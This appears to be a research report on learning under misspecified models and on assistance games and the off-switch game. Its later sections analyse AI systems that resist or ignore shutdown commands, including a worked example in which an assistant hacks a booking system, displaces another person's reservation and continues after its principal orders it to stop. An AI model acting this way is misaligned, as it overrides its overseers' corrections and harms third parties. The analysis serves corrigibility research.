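This example, not taken from a published study, shows how the agent can fail to settle. A myopic agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, each of which earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Under model A, actions 1 and 2 have success rates of 0.8 and 0.5, so action 1 is better. Under model B, the rates are 0.3 and 0.6, so action 2 is better. The agent takes action 1 whenever its weight on A is above one half.

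Suppose that the true rates are 0.4 and 0.5. The average change in the log-odds of A over B from one use of each action is

$$\Delta_1=0.4\ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.3}+0.6\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.7}\approx-0.359,$$

$$\Delta_2=0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.6}+0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.4}\approx+0.020.$$

Action 1 therefore yields evidence for B, and action 2 yields evidence for A. Whenever the agent comes to favour one model, it starts to collect data that favour the other, so it switches forever. Over a long run, the log-odds neither rise nor fall on average, and the evidence from the two actions must cancel. If $f$ is the share of rounds spent on action 1, then

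$$0.359f=0.020(1-f),$$

which gives $f\approx5.4\%$. At this share, A and B are equally close to the truth, and an agent with equal confidence in them is indifferent between the actions, so the pattern is a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

An observer can thus forecast how often the agent will take each action in the long run without being able to forecast its next move. Suppose the agent is close to even odds when it tries action 1 and fails. The log-odds drop to about −1.25, and returning to zero then takes an average of between 61 and 72 rounds of action 2. Six failures of action 2 in a row would be enough, but it can also take hundreds of rounds. An observer who always guesses action 2 will be right about 95% of the time but can't tell when the exceptions will come. Predicting every move requires reading the agent's current odds, which determine a myopic agent's choice.

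The constant switching does little harm here. Action 1 is worse than action 2 by 0.1 and the agent takes it in 5.4% of rounds, so it loses about 0.005 a round compared with always choosing action 2. The same frequency would be alarming if action 1 could do something irreversible. If each use had a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster, the agent would cause an average of one disaster every 18,600 rounds or so.

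Yaw Nyarko found this behaviour in 1991, in a monopolist who has a wrong model of demand and keeps changing his price. Drew Fudenberg, Gleb Romanyuk and Philipp Strack analysed a broader case in 2017, with two models and any finite number of actions. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) report in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* that this analysis determined when actions converge and when they don't. In some problems, beliefs settle if the agent is myopic but not if it is patient. Esponda and colleagues add that in some of these examples the action frequencies converge even though the actions never do.

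In one example, the agent wrongly believes that its two actions have no influence on an outcome. It ends up taking each action half the time and expecting a reward of one half. Its actual average reward is one quarter, and it never corrects the expectation.

### What decides whether the agent settles

Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, classify every case with two models and two actions. Their agent uses Thompson sampling and draws a new model every round. When the models recommend different actions, the outcome depends on the signs of $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. For models A and B above, the signs change at true success rates of about 0.561 for action 1 and 0.550 for action 2.

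| True rate of action 1 | True rate of action 2 | Name in Dai and colleagues | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.561 | below 0.550 | self-defeating | switches forever |
| above 0.561 | above 0.550 | self-confirming | settles on either action |
| above 0.561 | below 0.550 | uniform dominance | settles on action 1 |
| below 0.561 | above 0.550 | uniform dominance | settles on action 2 |

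Dai and colleagues place the self-defeating case outside the Berk–Nash framework because the agent's belief never converges to a point. The probability distribution of the belief converges, so an analyst can still predict how often the agent will hold each belief. They also point out that the signs depend on the truth and the models, not on how the agent chooses. In the example, any agent that takes action 1 when nearly sure of A and action 2 when nearly sure of B spends the same 5.4% of rounds on action 1, whether it is myopic or uses Thompson sampling.

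Their application is a firm that is unsure only about the overall level of demand, but is wrong about how strongly customers react to price. If it overestimates the reaction, it settles on one price, but if it underestimates the reaction, it may alternate between prices forever. Suppose the firm believes that sales are either 12 minus the price or 8 minus the price, but they are actually 15 minus twice the price. The best price under the optimistic model is 6, where the models predict sales of 6 and 2. Actual sales are 3, so the evidence favors the pessimistic model. The best price under that model is 4, where the models predict sales of 8 and 4. Actual sales are 7, so the evidence favors the optimistic model. The evidence is equally strong at both prices, so the firm charges each half the time and earns 23 a round on average.

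If the firm could instead believe in any level of demand, it could settle on a price of 5. Sales would then be 5, as the model with a demand level of 10 predicts, and 5 is the best price under that model. The firm would earn 25, less than the 28.1 it could earn if it knew the true demand. Dai and colleagues note this contrast between their two-model firm and earlier work, in which a continuous range of models and ordinary maximisation lead to a stable equilibrium. So a larger model class can make an agent more predictable even when the class still excludes the truth.

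### Errors that confirm themselves

Suppose that the true success rates in the two-action example are 0.7 and 0.9. Action 1 then raises the log-odds of A by 0.311 on average, and action 2 lowers them by 0.142, so taking either action tends to strengthen the agent's belief in the model that recommends it. An agent that settles on action 1 loses 0.2 in every round from then on, about 37 times as much as the agent that never settles.

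Early luck can decide which action the agent settles on. Suppose the agent starts just above even odds, so it tries action 1. This first try has a 30% chance of failing, and a failure lowers the odds so much that the agent has less than a one in 100,000 chance of ever trying action 1 again. If the first five tries all succeed, the chance that it ever abandons action 1 is below 8%. Two copies of the same agent in identical worlds can therefore end up with opposite policies because of a single result. An analyst who knows the starting odds can calculate the probability of each outcome, but not which one a given copy will reach.

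Making the agent explore a moderate amount does not solve the problem in this case. Suppose that a designer forces it to take action 2 in a tenth of all rounds. It sees action 2 succeed 90% of the time, but under its models the success rate can only be 50% or 60%. These results favour B, but the results of action 1 favour A more strongly, so the log-odds of A still rise by about 0.27 a round. The agent would have to take action 2 in more than 69% of rounds before the evidence favoured B overall. Esponda and Pouzo make the general point that an agent with a misspecified model can keep experimenting forever and still have false beliefs that depend on its own actions.

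In this example, at least, an overseer could notice the error, because model A predicts about 800 successes in 1,000 uses of action 1 and the agent gets about 700. The agent keeps the model because its only alternative fits those results even worse.

Some self-confirming errors don't show up in the results at all. In 2018, Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack studied an agent who overrates his own ability and has to learn some other fact about the world in order to choose well. When results disappoint him, he blames the other fact and changes his action accordingly, which makes the results worse. Esponda and colleagues list delegation and public policy among the applications. They report that Heidhues and colleagues proved that the agent's behaviour converges, assuming a unique equilibrium and a restriction on the shape of the noise.

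For example, suppose a manager's output equals her own skill plus her team's skill, minus half the distance between the amount of work she delegates and the team's skill. Her output is highest when the amount she delegates equals the team's skill. She overrates her own skill by 1 but starts by delegating the right amount. Her output is 1 lower than she expected, and the best explanation open to her is that the team's skill is 0.67 lower than it really is. She then delegates less, which lowers output further and makes the team look worse. Her estimate of the team stops falling when it is 2 too low, three times her first error about the team. At that point she produces 1 unit less per round than she would by delegating the right amount.

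At that point her model predicts her average output exactly, so an overseer who compared her forecasts with her results would find nothing wrong. He could discover the mistake only by having her delegate more, because her output would then rise, while her model predicts a fall.

### Which equilibria an agent can reach

A problem may have several equilibria, and an agent may be unable to reach some of them by learning. Esponda and colleagues find out which by following the frequencies of actions instead of beliefs. They prove that after many rounds, the posterior concentrates on models that are almost as close as possible given the frequencies so far, whether or not those frequencies converge. The frequencies alone therefore determine, approximately, what the agent will do next. A single round changes them by at most about $1/t$ after $t$ rounds, so they move almost smoothly, and always towards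 whichever actions the closest models recommend:

$$\frac{d\sigma}{ds}\in\{\text{mixtures of actions that are optimal under the closest models for }\sigma\}-\sigma,$$

where $s$ is roughly $\ln t$.

An equilibrium is attracting if the frequencies return to it from anywhere nearby, and repelling if small disturbances drive them away. Esponda and colleagues prove that the frequencies converge to a repelling equilibrium with probability zero. If a single equilibrium attracts from every starting point, the frequencies converge to it with certainty. If several equilibria attract, they show that under a slightly stronger condition an agent can reach each of them with a suitable prior. The agent's actual prior and early data determine which one it reaches.

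They illustrate this with an agent whose two actions produce average outcomes of 0 and 1, although it believes its actions make no difference. It takes the action with the higher average outcome only when its estimate of the average is between 1/3 and 2/3. The estimate has equilibria at 0, 1/3 and 2/3. If it starts slightly below 1/3, it falls to 0, and if it starts slightly above, it rises to 2/3. At 2/3 the estimate is stable, but the agent keeps switching between actions, choosing the one with the higher average outcome two thirds of the time.

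Esponda and colleagues prove that beliefs must settle in such problems, where one number indexes the models and exactly one model fits best for every pattern of actions, if there are finitely many equilibrium models. The best-fitting model can then only move up or down a line, whereas more dimensions would let it move in a circle. In another of their examples, an agent has three actions that influence the outcome, but again doesn't know that they do. Data produced mostly by action 1 make it prefer action 2, data mostly from action 2 make it prefer action 3, and data mostly from action 3 make it prefer action 1. The only equilibrium uses each action a third of the time, but it is repelling. The action frequencies cycle forever, so predictions based on the equilibrium would be wrong.

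This kind of cycle would be particularly awkward for an overseer, because the agent keeps to each action for longer as time goes on and so looks more and more as though it has settled. Since $s$ grows like the logarithm of time, each cycle takes longer than the one before by about the same factor. If one cycle ended at round 1,000 and the next at round 10,000, the one after that would end near round 100,000.

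Economists have extended these results. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack showed in 2021 that an agent's action can converge only to a uniform Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which the action is optimal under every model that best fits the data. Bohren and Hauser (2021) provided a framework for social learning, in which people with wrong models learn from one another. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025) reports that in its model of a society with a false prior, beliefs almost surely converge to a stable equilibrium, and they reach each stable equilibrium with positive probability.

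For larger model classes, Dai and colleagues give sufficient conditions under which a Thompson sampler's beliefs keep moving among all its models, and under which it gradually abandons some of them. They find that when the models' errors are roughly symmetric, endless movement among all the models becomes harder to sustain as the class grows, so the agent should usually end up with one model or keep rotating among a few. This suggests that an agent with a very large class may be less prone to endless switching than the two-model example implies, although any model it settles on would still be wrong.

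Agents with false models can survive competition with other agents, even though they choose worse actions, because a false belief can change how a rival responds. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2025) studies populations in which agents with different models meet in pairs. It gives conditions under which a false model can displace the correct one only if it leaves its holders something to learn, rather than fixing a single belief in advance. One application is a duopoly in which firms misjudge how demand responds to price.

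### How much harm a small error can do

All these examples use models that are badly wrong about something. In simple repeated choices, an agent with nearly correct models does nearly as well as one that knows the truth. If every model is within 0.01 of the true success rate of every action, a myopic agent always picks an action whose success rate is within 0.02 of the best, even if the feedback loop makes it switch forever or settle on the wrong action.

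Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, prove a bound of this kind for priors. Nature draws the agent's environment from a distribution $P$, while the agent uses Thompson sampling with a different prior $P'$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total variation distance between them, their largest disagreement about the probability of any event. If the average rewards of any two actions differ by at most $B$, then over $H$ rounds the wrong prior costs the agent an expected reward of at most

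$$2H^2\varepsilon B.$$

The proof compares the agent with a copy that has the right prior. In each round, the probability that the wrong prior changes the agent's choice is at most $2\varepsilon$ on average. The probability that it changes any choice in $H$ rounds is therefore at most $2H\varepsilon$, and a changed history can make the outcome worse by at most $HB$.

With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $B=1$, the loss is at most 0.2 over ten rounds and 20 over a hundred. From 500 rounds on, the bound is useless because it is at least $HB$, the most the agent could lose anyway. A better proof could not remove the square in general, because Simchowitz and colleagues construct priors for which the loss is about $H^2\varepsilon/2$. Their construction uses problems with far more actions than rounds and a very small $\varepsilon$.

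The bound also applies only to agents whose choices change gradually with their beliefs. Thompson sampling qualifies, as does any rule that relies on a fixed number of draws from the posterior. An agent that maximises expected reward exactly, such as the idealised agent AIXI, does not qualify, because a tiny change in its belief can make it switch actions.

If there is one true environment and the agent's class leaves it out, the agent's prior gives it zero weight, the distance $\varepsilon$ is 1, and the theorem's bound is useless. This holds even if the agent's best model is almost perfect, because total variation treats a coin with a bias of 0.501 as completely different from a fair one. The theorem is more helpful to a designer who expects to deploy an agent in many environments. If one in a thousand of them lies outside the agent's class and the prior is otherwise right, $\varepsilon$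 is 0.001 and the average loss over a short task is small, though the agent may still fail completely in the environments outside its class.

An agent that faces many short tasks can estimate the right prior from the earlier ones. For actions with independent success rates drawn from beta distributions, Simchowitz and colleagues show that the number of tasks needed to estimate the prior to within $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. If each task becomes twice as long, keeping the bound constant requires an $\varepsilon$ four times smaller, and so about sixteen times as many earlier tasks. This result assumes that the true prior belongs to the beta family, which is another realizability assumption, about the prior instead of the environment.

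Small errors of other kinds may do more damage than these bounds suggest. Dai and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Fan and Glynn, which found that slight misspecification can undermine algorithms optimised for repeated choices like these. But a large error may do no harm if it doesn't affect the agent's decision. Esponda and Pouzo describe a taxpayer who wrongly thinks that every extra unit of income is taxed at the same rate. Under their assumptions, he learns the correct average of the marginal rates at his own level of effort, so he works exactly as much as he should. Another taxpayer, who confuses the marginal rate with the average share of income paid in tax, is wrong about the quantity that determines his best choice, and works too much when taxes are progressive.

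### What an analyst needs to know

To use this theory, an analyst needs to know the agent's models, what each model predicts for every available action, and how the actions' true results compare with those predictions. The comparison can be coarse. In the two-action example, the analyst only needs to know whether the true success rates are above or below 0.561 and 0.550.

An analyst who knew the true results could sometimes add the true model to the agent's class, but she can often learn the signs of $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ without knowing those results. If she can read the agent's confidence in each model, she can make the agent repeat one action and see which model gains. With true rates of 0.4 and 0.5, about 85 trials of action 1 would show the sign of $\Delta_1$ at three standard errors. Action 2 would take about 890 trials, because its results barely distinguish the models.

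If the actions refute their own models, their average effects on the log-odds give her the long-run frequencies, and she needs the current odds only to predict the next move. If the actions confirm their models, she also needs the agent's prior and early data to know where it will end up. She also needs to know how the agent updates its beliefs, because an agent that learns more slowly than Bayes' rule prescribes can end up with different beliefs. The environment must also stay the same, because a small drift in a true success rate, such as from 0.54 to 0.56 for action 2, can move the agent from endless switching to a permanent choice.

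For a very capable agent, most of this information would be hard to get. Even a class with a thousand models and a hundred actions requires 100,000 comparisons between a prediction and the truth, and the agent's models may not exist as a list that anyone can read. Making the agent repeat an action is safe only if the action can be undone, so an overseer cannot use this method to test irreversible actions, whose results she most needs to know in advance.

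## Working out what happens when the agent misjudges its human principal

The monopolist with a false model of demand could at least count his revenue after every round. A machine that works for a person has no such figure to check, because it is meant to maximise how much she values the results. It has to infer her goals from what she says and does, which requires a model of how people act on their goals. If that model is wrong, the machine may predict everything else correctly and still pursue something she doesn't want.

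### How an assistance game infers a reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this kind of inference its standard form. Their assistance game has two players, a human and a robot, who act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. She knows θ, while the robot starts with only a prior over its possible values. When she takes an action $a$ in a situation $s$, the robot updates by Bayes' theorem:

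$$P(\theta\mid s,a)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid s,\theta).$$

The last factor, the human model, gives the probability that a person with goal θ would act this way, and everything the robot learns about her goals depends on it.

Inverse reinforcement learning, the older method that assistance games developed from, assumes that the human acts optimally, as if the robot were not there. A common weaker assumption is that she is Boltzmann-rational, or noisily rational, which means she chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value to her. She therefore makes minor mistakes more often than serious ones.

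In an example from the 2016 paper, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52 and she works as she would alone, she makes two paperclips. A robot whose prior is uniform from 0 to 1 then infers that θ is above one half, with an average of three quarters, and makes 90 paperclips. These are worth 46.8 to her, while 50 of each would have been worth 50. She can get 50 of each by making one paperclip and one staple. Her own two items are then worth 0.04 less to her, but a robot that assumes she is working as if alone will infer that θ is exactly one half and make 50 of each.

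A designer might instead build the robot to expect this sort of teaching. The robot would then infer from two paperclips that θ is above 0.55, because a teacher with a weaker preference would have made one of each. If the human was not teaching, the robot has given her true preference a probability of zero, and no later evidence can restore it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares this mismatch with the reverse, in which the human teaches a robot that doesn't expect it. It proves that the human does better under the reverse mismatch in any game with shared payoffs.

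In *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, Wyeth objects to how assistance games model the human. He thinks these games work if the machine reliably identifies the intended human as its principal, and if she is either perfectly rational or irrational only in ways the designer can specify exactly. To him, this "sounds doomed".

### The case for letting the human switch the machine off

The best-known safety argument for assistance games comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action whose value to the human, $U$, it doesn't know. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's incentive to wait is

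$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],0\},$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she lets an action of value $U$ go ahead.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 4. If the human is rational and knows what the action is worth to her, she will stop it exactly when it is harmful, so waiting has an expected value of 7 and Δ is 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, Δ is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of $U$.

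The robot gains from waiting only because the human's decision gives it information about $U$. If it believes she is just as likely to switch it off whether the action is good or bad, waiting can never be better than both acting immediately and switching itself off.

She may also make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, waiting is worth $7-10e$, so the robot waits only if $e$ is below 0.3. In this symmetric case, it defers only if it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than it is. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car can be nearly sure what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

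In their calculations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model an imperfect human as noisily rational, meaning she makes mistakes less often as the stakes rise. At a noise level of 5 on their scale, she misjudges an action worth ±1 about 45% of the time and one worth ±10 about 12% of the time. The model cannot represent someone who is reliably wrong about an important matter.

### When the robot is wrong about her

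The robot's decision depends on how often it assumes the human errs, so a wrong model of her can make it too independent or too obedient. If she errs 5% of the time but the robot assumes 35%, it will act without asking when it would have been better to wait. If she errs 40% of the time but the robot assumes 5%, it will follow orders that it should question.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) showed that if a human is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers her preferences and acts on them can always do better than one that follows her literal orders. They also studied how this advantage shrinks when the robot is wrong about how rational she is or which features of the world she cares about. They concluded that robots should decide intelligently when to obey, but err on the side of obedience.

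Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gave examples in which a programmer's mistake in the reward function removes the robot's incentive to follow shutdown commands. He wanted designs that would still shut down under weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module, rather than of the whole prior and reward function. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a dispute over whether ignoring shutdown commands is a feature or a bug. When a robot refuses an order it thinks is mistaken, it helps the human if it is right about her goals and harms her if it is wrong. An observer who sees only the refusal can't tell which has happened.

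Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a related objection, "fully updated deference", as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The robot defers because the human knows something about her goals that it doesn't. Once it has learned everything it can from her, it no longer has this reason to defer. In the example above, a robot that is 99% sure its action is good will wait only if it thinks her error rate is below 1%.

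If a robot's model class contains the truth, it is fair to reply that the robot no longer needs to defer once it has correctly learned the human's goals. But a robot with a wrong model of the human can become just as confident in the wrong goal, and it will stop deferring at the same level of confidence.

*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an agent of this kind reliably shuts down when it should: the agent knows its principal's values, knows everything she observes, and controls its own shutdown, and she never asks for shutdown when continuing would be better. The last condition is hard for a person to meet, and an agent with a wrong model of its principal may not meet the first.

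*The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that Garber and colleagues extended the off-switch game in 2025 to players with different information, and found that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. For example, a machine may know that an alarming reading comes from a broken sensor and that its operator will react to the reading. If the machine can't tell her about the fault, it may resist because it expects her to shut it down over a false reading.

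### Twenty answers and an order to stop

The following example is a calculation made for this report, not an experimental result. Its setting comes from *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024), in which an assistant has to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's reservation with its user's. The user sees only that she has a table, so she gives the assistant a thumbs-up.

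Suppose the assistant initially considers two possible goals for its principal equally likely. Her true goal is to get a table only if nobody else loses theirs, and the wrong one is to get a table by any means. The assistant asks her to judge 20 past bookings for which the two goals imply different judgments. Under its model of her, each answer has an independent 0.9 probability of being right, so each answer multiplies the odds of the goal it supports by 0.9/0.1, or 9.

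In 12 of the 20 cases, the harm was hidden from her, so her answers support the wrong goal. The other eight support the true one. The assistant then believes the wrong goal at odds of

$$\frac{9^{12}}{9^{8}}=9^4=6{,}561\text{ to }1.$$

Now she finds out what the assistant has been doing and orders it to stop. If it treats this order as one more answer with the same reliability, the odds in favor of the wrong goal drop to 729 to 1. It will carry on unless the harm under the true goal is more than 729 times the benefit under the wrong one. Three more such orders would only bring the odds to even.

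Asking more questions of the same kind makes the error worse, because her mistakes all come from what she can't see and so don't cancel out. If 120 of 200 answers were wrong, the odds in favour of the wrong goal would be about 10^38 to 1. This follows from Berk's theorem, because the wrong goal combined with a 90% success rate is the closest model to her actual answers. Someone who knew both the assistant's assumption and her blind spot could predict the result with confidence, but a person who knew only that the assistant's designers built it to serve her would probably expect the opposite.

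An agent may also discard the evidence of its error. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. A robot built to store only these would keep the odds of 6,561 to 1 but not how badly both goals fit the answers. If it also kept the answers, it could calculate that even the better goal would produce so few matches only about four times in 10,000.

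The assumed error rate causes most of the overconfidence. Suppose the assistant instead considers every success rate from 50% to 100% equally likely and learns the rate from her answers. The odds in favour of the wrong goal are then only 4.2 to 1, and an order to stop lowers them to 2.8 to 1. The assistant still favours the wrong goal, but it will now stop if the possible harm is about three times the possible benefit.

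If the assistant goes further and considers every success rate from 0% to 100%, it learns nothing about her goal. A person who has the true goal and is right 40% of the time gives each answer with the same probability as one who has the wrong goal and is right 60% of the time. The odds between the goals therefore stay even, whatever she answers and however often the assistant asks. The assistant can learn which answers she tends to give but not whether they are mistakes.

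### Behaviour doesn't reveal which actions are mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general version of this result. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only her policy, $\pi=p(R)$. They assume he knows this policy perfectly, so he can predict what she will do in every situation. He still can't work backwards to her reward function, because for any reward function there is some planner that turns it into exactly the same behaviour.

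This ignorance can lead to high regret. If $R$ is a possible reward function, so is its negative, $-R$. For any policy, the agent's regret under $R$ plus its regret under $-R$ equals the difference between the best and worst results possible under $R$, so at least one of the two regrets is half that difference or more. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards.

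Results of this kind usually lose their force once the observer prefers simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that simplicity doesn't help here, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person has no preferences at all and just happens to behave in this way.
- She is perfectly rational, and every action she takes is exactly what she wants at that moment.
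- She dislikes everything she does and always picks the worst available action.

Every explanation has to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each of the three absurd explanations adds only a few instructions to that description. A sensible explanation has to specify how strong each of her biases is in each situation and account for details such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what she will pay for chocolate more than for wine. If this takes 100 additional bits, a simplicity prior favours the absurd explanation by a factor of 2^100. Observing more of her behaviour can't change that ratio, because both explanations predict the same actions.

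Another explanation reverses both her reward and the way she pursues it. It is about as simple as the sensible explanation and predicts the same behaviour, but an agent that adopted it would work directly against her.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are simple, given a programming language in which a few basic operations are short. They argue, but do not prove, that every sensible explanation is more complex. Their evidence is that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between people in one culture, and even within one person when the order of the questions changes. They also point out that thousands of years of work on human rationality have produced no simple rule for separating values from biases.

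Armstrong and Mindermann concede that simplicity depends on the programming language, and that in some languages the sensible explanation is the shortest. But whoever chose such a language would have to know the sensible explanation already, so the assumption has only moved into the choice of language.

A better reply is that people work out one another's values all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this too, and conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone. One might be that people are more often right than wrong about simple matters in plain view. The assistant with the 20 answers could use this assumption to discount its principal's judgements of bookings whose harm she couldn't see. Learning values is therefore still possible under the theorem, but the designer has to add an assumption that the data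 don't contain, and may choose a wrong one.

### How much damage a small error does

Designers would worry less about choosing the wrong human model if small errors in it caused only small errors about values. Hong and Bhatia (2022) showed in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that an adversary could choose a tiny bias in a person's behaviour that makes the error in the inferred reward arbitrarily large. But they also identified assumptions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. They checked these findings in discrete and continuous control tasks, using simulated and human data.

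A calculation separate from their proof shows how both can be true. For a Boltzmann-rational person with a noise level of 1, the difference in value between two options is $\ln(q/(1-q))$, where $q$ is the probability that she picks the better one. If she picks the worse option once in a thousand choices, the difference is 6.9. If she picks it once in a billion, the difference is 20.7. The inferred difference triples even though $q$ changes by less than 0.001. But if $q$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9, an error of 0.01 in $q$ changes the inferred difference by at most about 0.11. An agent can therefore misjudge the strength of people's preferences most when they almost always choose the same option.

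Skalse and Abate (2022) studied the same question in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for the three most common human models, which treat people as optimal, as Boltzmann-rational, or as maximising a mixture of reward and randomness. For each model, they worked out exactly which differences between a person's behaviour and the model would lead the agent to a faulty conclusion about her reward. Some errors are harmless. For example, if the agent assumes that a Boltzmann-rational person is twice as noisy as she is, it overestimates all the differences in reward by a factor of two but still ranks her options correctly.

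In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines this work with an analysis of how many reward functions fit the same behaviour. These mathematical results show what can go wrong, but they don't establish how often it does.

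One parameter in these models is the discount rate, which is how much less a person values a reward for each step she has to wait. Suppose she discounts by 1% per step and is indifferent between one unit of reward now and a larger reward in 100 steps. The larger reward must then be worth 2.7 units to her when it arrives. An agent that thinks she discounts by 2% will infer that it is worth 7.5. If the same reward later becomes available in ten steps, she would give up at most 2.5 units now to get it, but the agent would give up as many as 6.2 on her behalf.

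Experiments from before the current generation of AI systems support the same conclusion. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various kinds of irrationality in small random decision problems and in a driving task. Some kinds made it harder for a robot to infer their rewards, and others made it easier. But these differences were small compared with how much worse the robot's inferences became when it always wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality. In one grid world, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a more distant one. The robot concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one, although she never compared them. In these simulations, knowing how a person was irrational mattered more than how irrational she was.

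### What has changed since 2025

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only with small sets of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant for a Minecraft-like building task with about 10^400 possible goals. *The Oversight Game* describes this method as the first scalable way to solve assistance games. It also reports that these games may have advantages over the usual training on human feedback because they explicitly model the interaction and the assistant's uncertainty about the goal.

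A goal space of that size also makes the human model more important. Identifying one of 10^400 equally likely goals takes about 1,330 bits of information, and a yes-or-no answer that is right 90% of the time provides at most 0.53 bits. An assistant that had to identify the goal exactly from such answers would need at least 2,500 of them. An assistant can help without knowing every detail, and it also learns from what people build. But it still has to apply its human model many times, so a systematic error in that model can accumulate.

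*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) reduces the computation instead. It shows that a robot can solve the full game exactly, during operation, in a class of problems where a single step can resolve its uncertainty about the human's goal. The human chooses her action partly to inform the robot, and the robot interprets the action on that assumption. But a robot that reaches a conclusion in one step has little chance to discover that the assumption was wrong.

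Other recent papers question whether a person's goals fit the assumed form. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on Isaiah Berlin's view that some human values have no common measure. If Berlin is right, the utility function that an assistance game tries to estimate doesn't exist. An agent could then be unsure which utility function a person has but wrongly certain that she has one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) changes the game to relax this assumption. A person with incomplete preferences may be unable to rank two options, even as equally good. With non-Archimedean utilities, some considerations take absolute priority, so no number of convenient bookings could compensate for a death. This enlarges the set of possible goals, but the agent still has to learn them from what the person does.

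A different approach makes shutdown depend less on the agent's beliefs about its principal's goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) begins with an agent that maximises a single stream of reward. The agent can switch itself off and get zero forever, or tamper with its reward and get more than twice the normal maximum at every later step. The paper proves that no single reward function of this kind meets all the standard conditions for accepting correction in every such environment. It proposes giving the agent several reward functions in strict order of priority, with those for safety ahead of the one for its task. This is closer to Carey's small, verified module. The agent still has to recognise which actions count as tampering or as preventing shutdown, but it no longer has to infer a person's whole set of values first.

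*The Oversight Game* studies when a human with limited attention should check an agent's actions, and doesn't try to infer what the human wants. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent may treat human intervention as a drawback whatever its goal. It calls the case for deference the best available reply to this argument, but adds that deference degrades if the human is irrational or the agent is overconfident. Progress since 2025 has made assistance games much easier to compute, but they still depend on an assumed link between goals and behaviour.

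### Defining the principal as a program

Computational superimitation, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel are developing, defines the principal differently. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) describes a closely related proposal, physicalist superimitation, in which one agent adopts another's preferences and pursues them more effectively than the other agent could. Unlike an ordinary imitator, a superimitator should copy the other agent's aims but not its mistakes.

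To do this, the machine has to find its principal in the world. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, uses hypotheses that describe both the physical state of the universe and the results of computations. From such a hypothesis, a mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations the universe carries out. The principal is then defined as a program that runs in the universe, rather than as whoever sits at a particular terminal. In an earlier protocol of this family, the machine looked for the programs that had led to its creation, and a classifier picked out the right ones. Seizing the terminal would not change which programs these were, so this definition avoids one of the problems that Wyeth describes.

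The machine must still infer the program's goal. A program contains more information than the behaviour it produces, because two programs can produce the same behaviour through different internal processes. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which concerns behaviour alone, therefore doesn't apply directly. But the designer still needs a rule that identifies some feature of the program as its goal, and that rule is a normative assumption. The earlier protocol might also have had serious gaps in its definition of the programs that led to the machine's creation, and it had no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier.

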